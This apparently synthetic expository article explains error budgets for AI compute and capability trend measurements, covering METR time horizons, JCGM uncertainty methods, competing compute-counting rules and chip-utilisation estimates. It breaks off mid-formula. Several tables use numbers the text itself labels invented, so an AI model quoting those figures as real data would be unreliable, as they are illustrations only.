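# Error budgets and unverifiable assumptions in measuring AI compute use and capability trends

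## What an error budget is and why AI trends need one

An error budget lists every source of error in a measurement, the size of each, and how they combine. Metrologists, who study measurement, draw one up so that people who use a figure can tell how far to trust it. The practice developed for measuring lengths, masses and voltages, but it applies just as well to any number calculated from other numbers. Most figures about the pace of AI progress are calculated this way.

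Most of those figures come from two records. The first is of training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The second is of capability scores, which measure how well models do on tests. The best-known scores are the time horizons that METR, a nonprofit, estimates for each major model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 4 minutes, which means GPT-4 has roughly an even chance of completing a software task that takes a professional 4 minutes.

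People summarize both records with a growth rate or a doubling time, which is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold each year, doubling every five or six months. For capability, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon grows tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months.

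Forecasts depend heavily on such rates. The same post projects that models will reach time horizons of about six months by early 2028 if the pace holds. A quantity that grows tenfold a year grows a hundredfold in two years, while one that grows fivefold a year grows twenty-fivefold. Journalists have compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a chip keeps doubling, as in The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the commentator foxphilip advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than any single point, since it hardly matters whether a model's "true" time horizon is 12 hours or 16. Whether that is good advice depends on what kind of error the points contain.

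### Random error, shared error and drift

Suppose a person who weighs exactly 70 kg uses a noisy bathroom scale. The readings are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with a typical error of 0.5 kg. This is random error, and averaging reduces it. The typical error of an average of *n* independent readings is the error of one reading divided by √*n*, so averaging 25 readings reduces the error from 0.5 kg to 0.1 kg, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.05 kg.

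If the zero of the scale is also 2 kg too high, every reading contains the same extra 2 kg, and so does the average. After 100 readings the owner gets 72 kg, give or take 0.05 kg, which is wrong by forty times the stated margin. An error that affects many measurements in the same direction is called a shared error. This one doesn't affect measured changes in weight. If the owner's weight drops to 67 kg, the scale goes from 72 to 69 kg and still shows the correct loss of 3 kg, because both readings include the same offset.

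Drift is a shared error whose size changes over time. If a weakening spring makes the scale read 0.1 kg heavier each week, a person whose weight never changes will seem to gain 2 kg in 20 weeks. A line fitted to the weekly averages will rise by 0.1 kg a week, entirely because of the drift. Taking more readings each week only makes this false slope look more certain.

Watching the slope of a series of weighings works if the scale is noisy or has a fixed offset, but it is misleading if the scale's spring is weakening, because the growing error changes the slope. The same is true of AI trends. If every estimate of training compute were double the true value, the doubling time would not change. If the estimates were right for the early models but double the true value for the latest ones, the record would contain one doubling that never happened. Test scores could drift too, for instance if more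 of the test questions leaked into training data every year.

### The budget as metrologists write it

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, recognised that laboratories had no agreed way of stating uncertainty. A working group settled the principles in 1980. The full procedure is in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which metrologists know as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which produced it, is made up of eight international organisations for units, standards, science and laboratory accreditation.

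The procedure starts with a formula. Few quantities come straight off an instrument, so the metrologist writes the quantity of interest *Y* as a function of the inputs that determine it, *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ). Each input then gets a standard uncertainty *u*(*x*ᵢ), which is a standard deviation. If the errors in the inputs are independent of one another, the combined uncertainty *u*_c follows from

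*u*_c(*y*)² = Σ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)² *u*(*x*ᵢ)²

The derivative in each term is the sensitivity of the result to that input, meaning how much the result changes for a small change in the input. The terms add as squares because independent errors partly cancel. When *f* only multiplies and divides, the rule simplifies to adding the squares of the percentage uncertainties.

JCGM allows two ways to evaluate each uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations. A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate, a handbook or experience. The labels describe how the uncertainty was evaluated, not whether the error is random or shared. Type B evaluations are not necessarily less reliable. A standard deviation calculated from only ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%, and a good specification can easily be more reliable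 than that. For training compute, there is often little choice but to use Type B, because developers do not train a frontier model repeatedly to let outsiders measure the variation.

One of JCGM's worked examples combines both types and shows how a budget can allow for drift. Repeated readings of a voltage have a Type A uncertainty of 12 microvolts. The voltmeter was last calibrated 20 months earlier, and its maker states limits for an instrument between one and two years past calibration, which here come to plus or minus 15 microvolts. If every value within those limits is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 15/√3, or 8.7 microvolts. The combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), about 15 microvolts. This calculation relies on the maker's stated limits for how far the instrument may drift as it ages, and tests for AI models come with no such limits.

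An AI estimate can go through the same steps. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) estimated the carbon emissions from training 5,227 models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Disclosure was patchy, so they sorted the models into three tiers by how much the developers had revealed, and filled the gaps with patterns from the better-documented ones. When they had to work from compute, they multiplied training FLOP by the chip's power, the data centre's overhead, an allowance for restarts and debugging, and the carbon intensity of the local electricity, then divided by the chip's speed. They put the data-centre overhead at 1.2 to 1.7. Under the voltmeter rule, that range becomes 1.45 with a standard uncertainty of 0.14, or about 10%. The other two uncertainties in this partial budget are invented for illustration.

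| Input | Relative standard uncertainty | Its square |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 30% (invented) | 0.09 |
| Carbon intensity of electricity | 20% (invented) | 0.04 |
| Data-centre overhead | 10% (from the range 1.2 to 1.7) | 0.01 |
| Combined | 37% | 0.14 |
| Left out | Chip power, chip speed, restarts | unknown |

The table is already useful for deciding which estimates to improve. Halving the uncertainty in the overhead would reduce the total uncertainty only from 37% to 36%, which is hardly worth the effort. Halving the uncertainty in the FLOP would reduce the total to 27%.

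It also misses faulty assumptions in *f* itself, which no percentage error on an input can cover. In the formula of Wang and colleagues, the number of chips and their utilisation (roughly, the share of peak speed that they achieve) raise the power and shorten the running time by the same factor, so both cancel out. That holds only if a chip at half speed draws half the power, but idle chips still draw some.

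Another assumption that can fail is that errors are independent, and the resulting mistake in the total uncertainty can be large. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against one standard resistor with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, then connected in series to make 10,000 ohms. The formula for independent errors gives the total an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten resistors in the same direction. The remedy is to enter the shared influence once, as a separate input, so that it isn't counted as ten independent errors.

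Wang and colleagues put the carbon total at about 60,000 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 24,000 tonnes, or 40%. If the models were of similar size and their errors independent, a 37% error on each would shrink to about 0.5% in the total for all 5,227. The much wider 40% margin suggests that errors are correlated across many of the models, or that a few very large models dominate the total.

Measurements of AI capability can share a source of error. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on 62 selected AI systems and found that 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. That share would differ with another selection of systems. The 52 results are not independent checks, because shared tasks, protocols and fitting choices can bias them in the same direction.

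The last entry in an error budget covers what the budget omits. JCGM acknowledges that the calculated uncertainty cannot include an effect nobody has recognised, even though that effect adds to the error. The calculation also excludes mistakes in recording the data. A known offset should be corrected, and widening the margin to cover it instead is bad practice except in very special cases. JCGM's newer introduction to the method, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), warns that leaving out an important source of error can make results incompatible and lead to wrong decisions. An analyst should therefore publish the whole list of error sources, with enough detail for someone else to update the result when better data arrive.

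### Three kinds of assumption

Percentages suit inputs. Assumptions are more awkward, and what to do with one depends on whether anybody can check it.

Some assumptions can be tested now with public data. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on tasks they had kept out of the fit, and a curve that is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes predicted the results better than a straight line did. When an assumption can be tested like this, the analyst should run the test and use the result in the budget instead of the assumption.

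Other assumptions would become testable if someone disclosed or measured more. Costa found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the audit (those whose developers keep the parameters private), including every closed release from 2026. The developers could use their own logs to confirm or refute outsiders' assumptions about those training runs. For 29% of METR's tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because timed attempts were unobtainable or too few succeeded. More paid attempts could replace at least some of those estimates with measured times. Until then, the appropriate entry in the error budget is a Type B range, with a note of who could narrow it.

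The remaining assumptions cannot be tested with the kind of data collected. For example, a time horizon measures ability at software work in general only if METR's 228 tasks resemble that work, and more runs on the same tasks cannot show that they do. Other kinds of evidence, such as studies of models in real workplaces, might help test this assumption.

An assumption of this last kind should be stated as a condition of the claim, as in "if these tasks represent software work, the time horizon doubles every so many months." Widening the error bars to cover it means making up a number, such as an extra 20% for unrepresentative tasks, and JCGM cautions against confusing an evaluation of uncertainty with a safety limit.

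### Capability scores and the Keeling Curve

Nguyen and Fithian cite an essay by Jacob Steinhardt that compares METR's time-horizon chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that the chemist Charles David Keeling began on Mauna Loa, Hawaii, in 1958. The Keeling Curve showed that carbon dioxide was rising rapidly and gave governments something to plan around, and METR's chart could do the same for the risks of AI.

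Time horizons and the Keeling Curve have reasonably similar roles, but they are different kinds of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the Keeling Curve plots a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that others can criticise and improve. The air has some concentration of carbon dioxide whether or not anyone measures it, so if two good laboratories disagree about the same sample, at least one has made a mistake. But when two sets of tasks give the same model different time horizons, both results may be correct, since each describes performance on its own tasks.

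Costa writes a score as a function of the model's ability, the test, the version of the test, the prompting or agent set-up, the computing resources allowed per attempt, and the judge or scoring rule. Changing any of the other conditions can change the score even if the model stays the same. Metrologists face a milder version of this problem. JCGM notes that the length of a steel bar must be reported with the temperature and pressure if it is needed to the nearest micrometre, but not if it is needed only to the nearest millimetre. For a capability score, nobody knows in advance which conditions can safely be left out, so all of them need to be recorded.

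The units also differ in how consistent they are. One part per million of carbon dioxide is the same amount of gas at 300 parts per million as at 400. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that a jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

JCGM wrote its guide mainly for well-defined physical quantities that have an essentially unique value, so its method fits AI trends imperfectly. Training compute comes close to being such a quantity once someone specifies which operations to count, but a capability score does not. An incomplete definition of the thing measured, the first item on JCGM's list of sources of uncertainty, may well be the largest entry in a capability score's error budget.

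Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. The fitting does not use the models' release dates, so the statistical method did not build in the growth. The measurement could still have drifted, though. If more of the tasks had appeared in newer models' training data, part of the measured rise would come from that exposure rather than from greater ability.

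## Deciding which computation to count

Two careful people can report different training compute for the same model from the same records because they count different work as training. A developer may run many small experiments before the main run, use other models to write training text, and keep adjusting the model until its release. Heim and Koessler (2024) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the field had no standard way to measure the total.

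Thomson Reuters made Thomson-1.0-Large by further training Qwen3.5-397B, a model whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) anyone can download. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP of compute, which covers the company's own training stages but not the original training of Qwen3.5. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, assumes that Qwen3.5 learned from 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the published figure for its predecessor. If so, the original training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total for Thomson rises to 4.1 × 10²⁴, about nine times the reported figure. Both totals could be correct, because they count different stages of training.

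Most language models start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate model that the developer trains to judge answers.

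Models can also be trained on text that other models wrote, called synthetic data. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Much of the compute behind a student may therefore have gone into its teacher, and the rules below differ most on how to count that compute.

### Three counting rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the general rule in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best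 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights, or start a new model from the weights of an old one. In both cases, the European Commission counts the compute that produced the existing weights toward the new model's total. Under that rule, Qwen3.5's pre-training compute belongs in Thomson's cumulative total.

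The same annex lists compute that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which may be indistinguishable from other public text
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), since they only diagnose
- failed experiments and exploratory research that help only through the lessons people learn from them
- training the teacher in distillation
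- training reward models and other auxiliary models
- recomputing activations to save memory.

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes the text, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again.

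The annex gives no reason for exempting teachers and reward models. The exemption for teachers seems inconsistent with the rule on synthetic data, since a developer must count the compute a teacher uses to write private training text but not the compute used to train the teacher. These rules apply only to deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

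The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, counts less computation. Its *Issue Brief* recommends leaving out recomputed activations, because recomputing them saves memory but doesn't improve the model. It also recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. If a developer joins several models and trains the result together, all their compute counts. A chatbot and a safety filter that were never trained together have separate totals. Developers may also ignore small operations that together change the total by less than 5%. The brief has no rule for synthetic data, teacher models or reward models.

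Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argued for counting compute across the whole project, including data curation, teacher models, discarded branches and recomputation. They worried that a law applying above some compute total would give developers a reason to move work into whatever category doesn't count, which distillation makes easy. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million leaves out R1's training compute.

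Casper and colleagues made two exemptions. One is for work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting that work would discourage it. The other is for resources that are already openly available, since anyone can start from them for free. A regulator might still count a developer's own recent releases, perhaps those from the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, continue training it, and leave the earlier compute out of the total.

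This second exemption reverses the usual order of the rules. For Thomson, whole-project accounting would leave out Qwen3.5, which the cumulative EU rule includes, and would instead add the company's experiments, which could be large. Chen and colleagues estimated that computing for the final training run cost under $450,000, out of about $40 million for all development. Much of the rest went to staff and outside experts, so the ratio of total development compute to final-run compute must be smaller than the same ratio for spending, but no figure has been published.

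### One model, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and roughly 2 for generating text. At those rates, pre-training takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Recomputing every activation adds another forward pass, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer also owns a private teacher model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic text, and the developer keeps a fifth of it. The other amounts in the table are invented.

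| Use of compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission, cumulative | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generating synthetic text | no rule | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Training the teacher | no rule | – | 18.0 |
| Training the reward model | no rule | – | 0.3 |
| Failed runs and discarded branches | – | – | 4.0 |
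| Tests of general capability | – | – | 0.2 |
| Recomputed activations | – | – | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **9.8** | **11.6** | **37.1** |

If the developer assumes it can leave out synthetic data, teachers and reward models because the Forum doesn't mention them, the highest total is 3.8 times the lowest. At a growth rate of fourfold a year, that difference equals about a year of growth in training compute. The totals also fall on both sides of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, with one just below it at 9.8 × 10²⁴ and another above it at 11.6 × 10²⁴.

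Some of these totals depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. If the developer published the synthetic text, the EU total would fall from 11.6 to 9.8 and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply. If the teacher were someone else's open model, the whole-project total would fall from 37.1 to 19.1. If the developer used its teacher for five students, whole-project accounting would include the teacher's 18.0 in each student's total, so adding those totals would count the same operations five times.

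### What Epoch AI's database includes

Researchers who study trends mostly work from databases rather than regulatory filings, so they inherit the conventions of whoever compiled the data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the conventions for its widely used database of notable models. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, called a fused multiply-add. Epoch counts this step as two FLOP, to match how chipmakers usually report speed. Entering a source's count of multiply-adds as FLOP therefore gives half the correct figure.

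Epoch doesn't adjust its counts for precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission do the same, and the Forum argues that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. The convention is simple, but the hardware work per operation can change when developers switch to lower precision, so a trend in FLOP isn't quite a trend in hardware use.

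The database includes the compute behind any pretrained base model. Fine-tuning has its own column, and Epoch AI decides what goes there from the developer's description or from the unambiguous use of a pretrained model in a separate phase. Elsewhere, Epoch says its training compute estimates are the sum of pre-training and post-training (everything after pre-training), excluding extras such as synthetic data generation. For the invented model, that sum is 9.8, but an analyst who ignores the fine-tuning column may get 9.0. The gap is small here, but it could be very large for a model that gets most of its training after pre-training.

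Sometimes a single chart counts compute differently for different models. In one chart in *Limite 1B*, the figure for the small model includes pre-training, distillation and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. The chart counts a single training stage for one rival model and only the last trillion tokens before fine-tuning for another. The report discloses these differences in footnotes, but a reader who copied the points into a spreadsheet would lose that information.

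### How a fixed rule can bend a trend

A counting rule that omits some compute distorts the measured growth rate only when the omitted share changes. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute in one year, 9.5 of them for pre-training. Two years later it uses 250 units, with 150 for pre-training and the rest for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teacher models. Its total compute has grown fivefold a year, but an analyst who counts only pre-training will find growth of about fourfold a year, even though each pre-training figure is correct.

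The fourfold figure is a good measurement of pre-training compute, but using it to describe all the compute that goes into making models introduces an error that changes over time.

Pre-training's share of training compute has probably fallen. In a 2025 newsletter written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI estimated that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the AI Act was being drafted. Developers had since begun to use reinforcement learning heavily to teach models to reason. Epoch AI reported that compute for this reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If both rates held, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up in four to seven months. The faster rate can't last long, because reasoning training would soon use the entire compute budget, but even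 a short period of such growth is enough to change the share of training compute that a fixed rule counts.

Thomson is a more recent case. Reinforcement learning, including the models that judged the answers, accounts for about 44% of the compute that Chen and colleagues reported, but about 5% when the estimated pre-training compute of Qwen3.5 is included. The apparent size of the shift therefore also depends on the counting rule, and the 44% shouldn't be treated as typical of models a company trains from scratch.

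The compute used to generate synthetic training data can also matter. Epoch AI estimated that generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training budget, but called phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The AI Act includes this compute, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since rescinded, did not.

Distillation can distort a record even more. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute that went into the original. An analyst who looks only at the student would conclude that training had become about thirty times more efficient. Part of that gain is real, since the student needs less compute once a teacher exists, but the figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

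Counting rules can also change, which causes an abrupt shift in the data. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025) had no exemption for public synthetic data, and Casper and colleagues understood it to count teacher models. By July the Commission had exempted both. Casper and colleagues wanted developers to list each activity with its compute and the reasons for any estimate or exemption, mainly so that regulators could audit the list. Researchers could also use it to recalculate old totals under a new rule, which they can't do from a single number.

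### Are simple thresholds still worth having?

Epoch AI's second complaint was that a FLOP used in one kind of training may improve a model much more than a FLOP used in another, which more careful counting would not fix. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch's best guess was that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI had confirmed neither. Part of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer each question. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, similarly warned that distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models could quickly make FLOP thresholds a poor proxy for risk.

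Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds and wanted to simplify them further by counting only pre-training. The known scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's performance, describe pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute and, apart from one small robotics model, at most 14% in the cases they knew of. It was also impractical to track, because many companies fine-tune the same base model repeatedly. They accepted that later training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would, but thought regulators should address this by testing the finished model. They saw a compute threshold only as a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection.

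Their point about size is weaker now. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The practical point still holds. Epoch itself saw value in compute thresholds because developers allocate most compute before training begins, others can audit it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that use the most compute.

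A regulator using a compute threshold to filter models can work with a rough count. If the counting rule misses half the compute, the regulator can lower the threshold. Even at the original threshold, if compute grows fourfold a year, a model series that the undercount keeps below the threshold will usually cross it about six months later. An estimate of the growth rate is right only if the missing share stays constant, and public records rarely contain enough detail to check whether it did.

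## Estimating the compute of one training run

Once analysts have decided what to count, they can estimate the total for a single run in two standard ways. The hardware method starts from how many chips the developer used and for how long. The architecture method starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Which method an outsider can use depends mostly on what the developer has published.

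### The hardware method

Every AI chip has a theoretical peak speed, which the manufacturer prints on its specification sheet. Peak speed times the number of chips times the running time gives the most computation the chips could have done. Real chips never keep up that speed, so the analyst also multiplies by the utilisation. The European Commission writes the formula as

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

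where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the duration in seconds, *H* the peak speed in FLOP per second and *U* the average utilisation. If the number of chips changed during the run, the analyst calculates each period separately and adds the results.

Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020, as its worked example. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. The V100's peak speed depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits. OpenAI hadn't named the format, so Epoch assumed 16 bits, since a large company would probably have used the faster option by 2020. That gives a peak of 125 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second). Epoch also assumed a utilisation of 0.3.

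2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

So two of the inputs, the format and the utilisation, are Type B judgements.

It is easy to put the wrong peak speed into the formula. Nvidia's page for its recent servers lists 8-bit and 16-bit peaks that, according to a footnote, are for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Using these figures for ordinary training doubles the compute estimate, so *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) halves them to get the dense peaks.

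Some chips can't reach their official peak even on an ideal workload. *LLMQ* (2025) timed one very large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's L40S and got about 270 TFLOP/s out of an advertised 362. A consumer card, the 4090, ran slightly above its official peak in a similar test. These errors in the official peak cancel if the utilisation figure comes from the same chip and the same specification sheet, but not if the analyst takes it from a different chip.

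### The architecture method

Most language models are transformers. In a dense transformer, every parameter helps to process every token, and the training compute is approximately

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model processes in training. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

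The 6 is the number of FLOP used per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiply-add, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights and on its inputs. The second result is needed to continue the calculation in the layer before it. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that the compute for updating the weights is usually negligible, because it happens only once per large batch of data.

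*D* counts repeated data each time the model trains on it. Another model in the European Commission's examples trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion. Using the dataset's size as *D* would make the compute estimate 164 times too low.

The rule has two smaller errors that pull in opposite directions. It counts the embedding parameters, a table in which the model looks up each token, although a lookup takes no arithmetic. It leaves out the part of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to the others) that does arithmetic without using any parameters. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) corrects both:

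FLOP per token = 6 × (*P* − *P*_embedding) + 12 × layers × width × context length

Here the width is the number of values that attention handles per token in each layer, and the context length is the number of tokens the model processes at once. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) used the same convention for a model with 8 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens, and got 57.9 billion FLOP per token. The simple rule gives 48.2 billion, so the correction adds 20%. Part of that 20% depends on the counting convention. A language model uses only earlier tokens to predict the next one, so the software can skip about half of the attention arithmetic. Counting only the other half reduces the correction to 7%.

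The correction is smaller for larger models at the same context length. With the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the report on Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the formula adds about 8%, but the correction grows with context length. Meta also trained that model on contexts of 131,072 tokens, where the full attention term is larger than the parameter term.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so *P* must include only the parameters that are active for a given token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, on 23.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas counting all the parameters would give 7.2 × 10²⁵, which is 21 times too high.

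Epoch AI prefers the architecture method when it has enough information, because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. For many closed models, though, outsiders know neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, so they have to estimate compute from the hardware.

### What utilisation do large runs reach?

Chips fall short of their peak partly because they wait for data from memory, which has not sped up as much as arithmetic has. In a large cluster, they also wait for results from other chips, and some work doesn't divide evenly among them. Epoch AI puts the typical utilisation of large distributed runs at 0.3 to 0.5.

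The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Engineers measure how many tokens the cluster processes per second, multiply by the FLOP per token from an architecture formula, and divide by the cluster's peak speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that no counter in the chip measures MFU. An analyst who puts a developer's MFU into the hardware formula therefore largely gets back the developer's own architecture estimate, so the result isn't an independent check on it.

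MFU also depends on conventions. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports two MFUs for the same training set-up: 43.7% counting all the attention arithmetic, and 38.9% counting only the necessary half. DeepSeek did much of this training in an 8-bit format but calculated both figures against the chip's 16-bit peak. The 8-bit peak is about twice as high, so multiplying it by either percentage would roughly double the compute estimate.

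Several teams have published figures for large runs. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) timed a trillion-parameter model in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, and *MegaScale* (2024) gives timings for a 175-billion-parameter model. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculated the figure for Meta's LLaMA 65B from the training speed Meta had disclosed. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) covers a model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. The other figures come from the reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Beam.

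| Model | Type | Published | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter test | Dense | 2021 | 3,072 | 52% |
| LLaMA 65B | Dense | 2023 | 2,048 | 49% |
| 175-billion-parameter test | Dense | 2024 | 12,288 | 55% |
| Llama 3 405B | Dense | 2024 | 8,192–16,384 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 2025 | 2,048 | 39% or 44% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Mixture of experts | 2025 | about 6,000 | 30% |
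| Beam | Mixture of experts | 2026 | 6,144 | 18–21% |

A utilisation range of 0.3 to 0.5 describes dense models fairly well, though it is slightly low. The older figures that Epoch AI collected vary more, from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. For mixture-of-experts models, the range looks too high. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) offers a reason. It reports training one such model on several kinds of chip, with lower utilisation on the faster ones. Sending tokens to experts and collecting the results involves moving a lot of data, and a chip with faster arithmetic doesn't move data proportionally faster.

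Published figures are probably also too high. Many come from engineers demonstrating a new training system, and they usually give the speed when training is running smoothly. Formula *C* requires the average speed over the whole duration, including time when no useful computation happens.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a utilisation of 21% in steady running and 18% on average. The average was lower because the cluster was slow for a while after each restart. Training recovered from interruptions 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour. Only 77% of the 21.9 calendar days went into steps that the final model kept. Some of the rest was lost to failures, and Reflection used the cluster for other things for 1.7 days. Utilisation over the whole period was therefore about 0.18 × 0.77, or 0.14. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates exactly but assumed a utilisation of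 0.3 to 0.5 would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6.

Benchmarks on the same hardware would not have helped estimate Beam's throughput. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,233 TFLOP/s per chip on Nvidia's GB300, while Beam's steady 21% utilization on that chip is about 470 TFLOP/s. The benchmark used 8-bit arithmetic and forced tokens to spread evenly among the experts, whereas Reflection trained Beam mostly in 16 bits.

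The evidence supports a utilization of 0.3 to 0.5 for dense models when the duration excludes downtime. The three mixture-of-experts runs suggest roughly 0.14 to 0.44, although three runs are few and only Beam's lower figure includes downtime. If developers have been moving to mixture-of-experts models while analysts kept the old range, hardware-based compute estimates for recent models will be too high, and compute will seem to have grown faster than it did.

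### An error budget for an invented run

Suppose an outsider believes that a developer trained a dense model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. The chip count could be wrong by a factor of 1.2 and the duration by a factor of 1.25, which means the true duration could be anywhere from 48 days (60 divided by 1.25) to 75 days (60 multiplied by 1.25). Factors suit compute better than percentages because the errors can be large, and an estimate can't be more than 100% too low.

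For utilisation, the analyst takes 0.3 to 0.5. The middle of that range in terms of factors is the geometric mean, √(0.3 × 0.5), or 0.39. Both ends are a factor of 1.29 away from it. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the central estimate is

10,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.39 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Because compute is a product, its logarithm is a sum. The rule for independent errors then applies to the logarithms, which add in quadrature, meaning as squares. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the factors for the inputs, the combined factor *F* is given by

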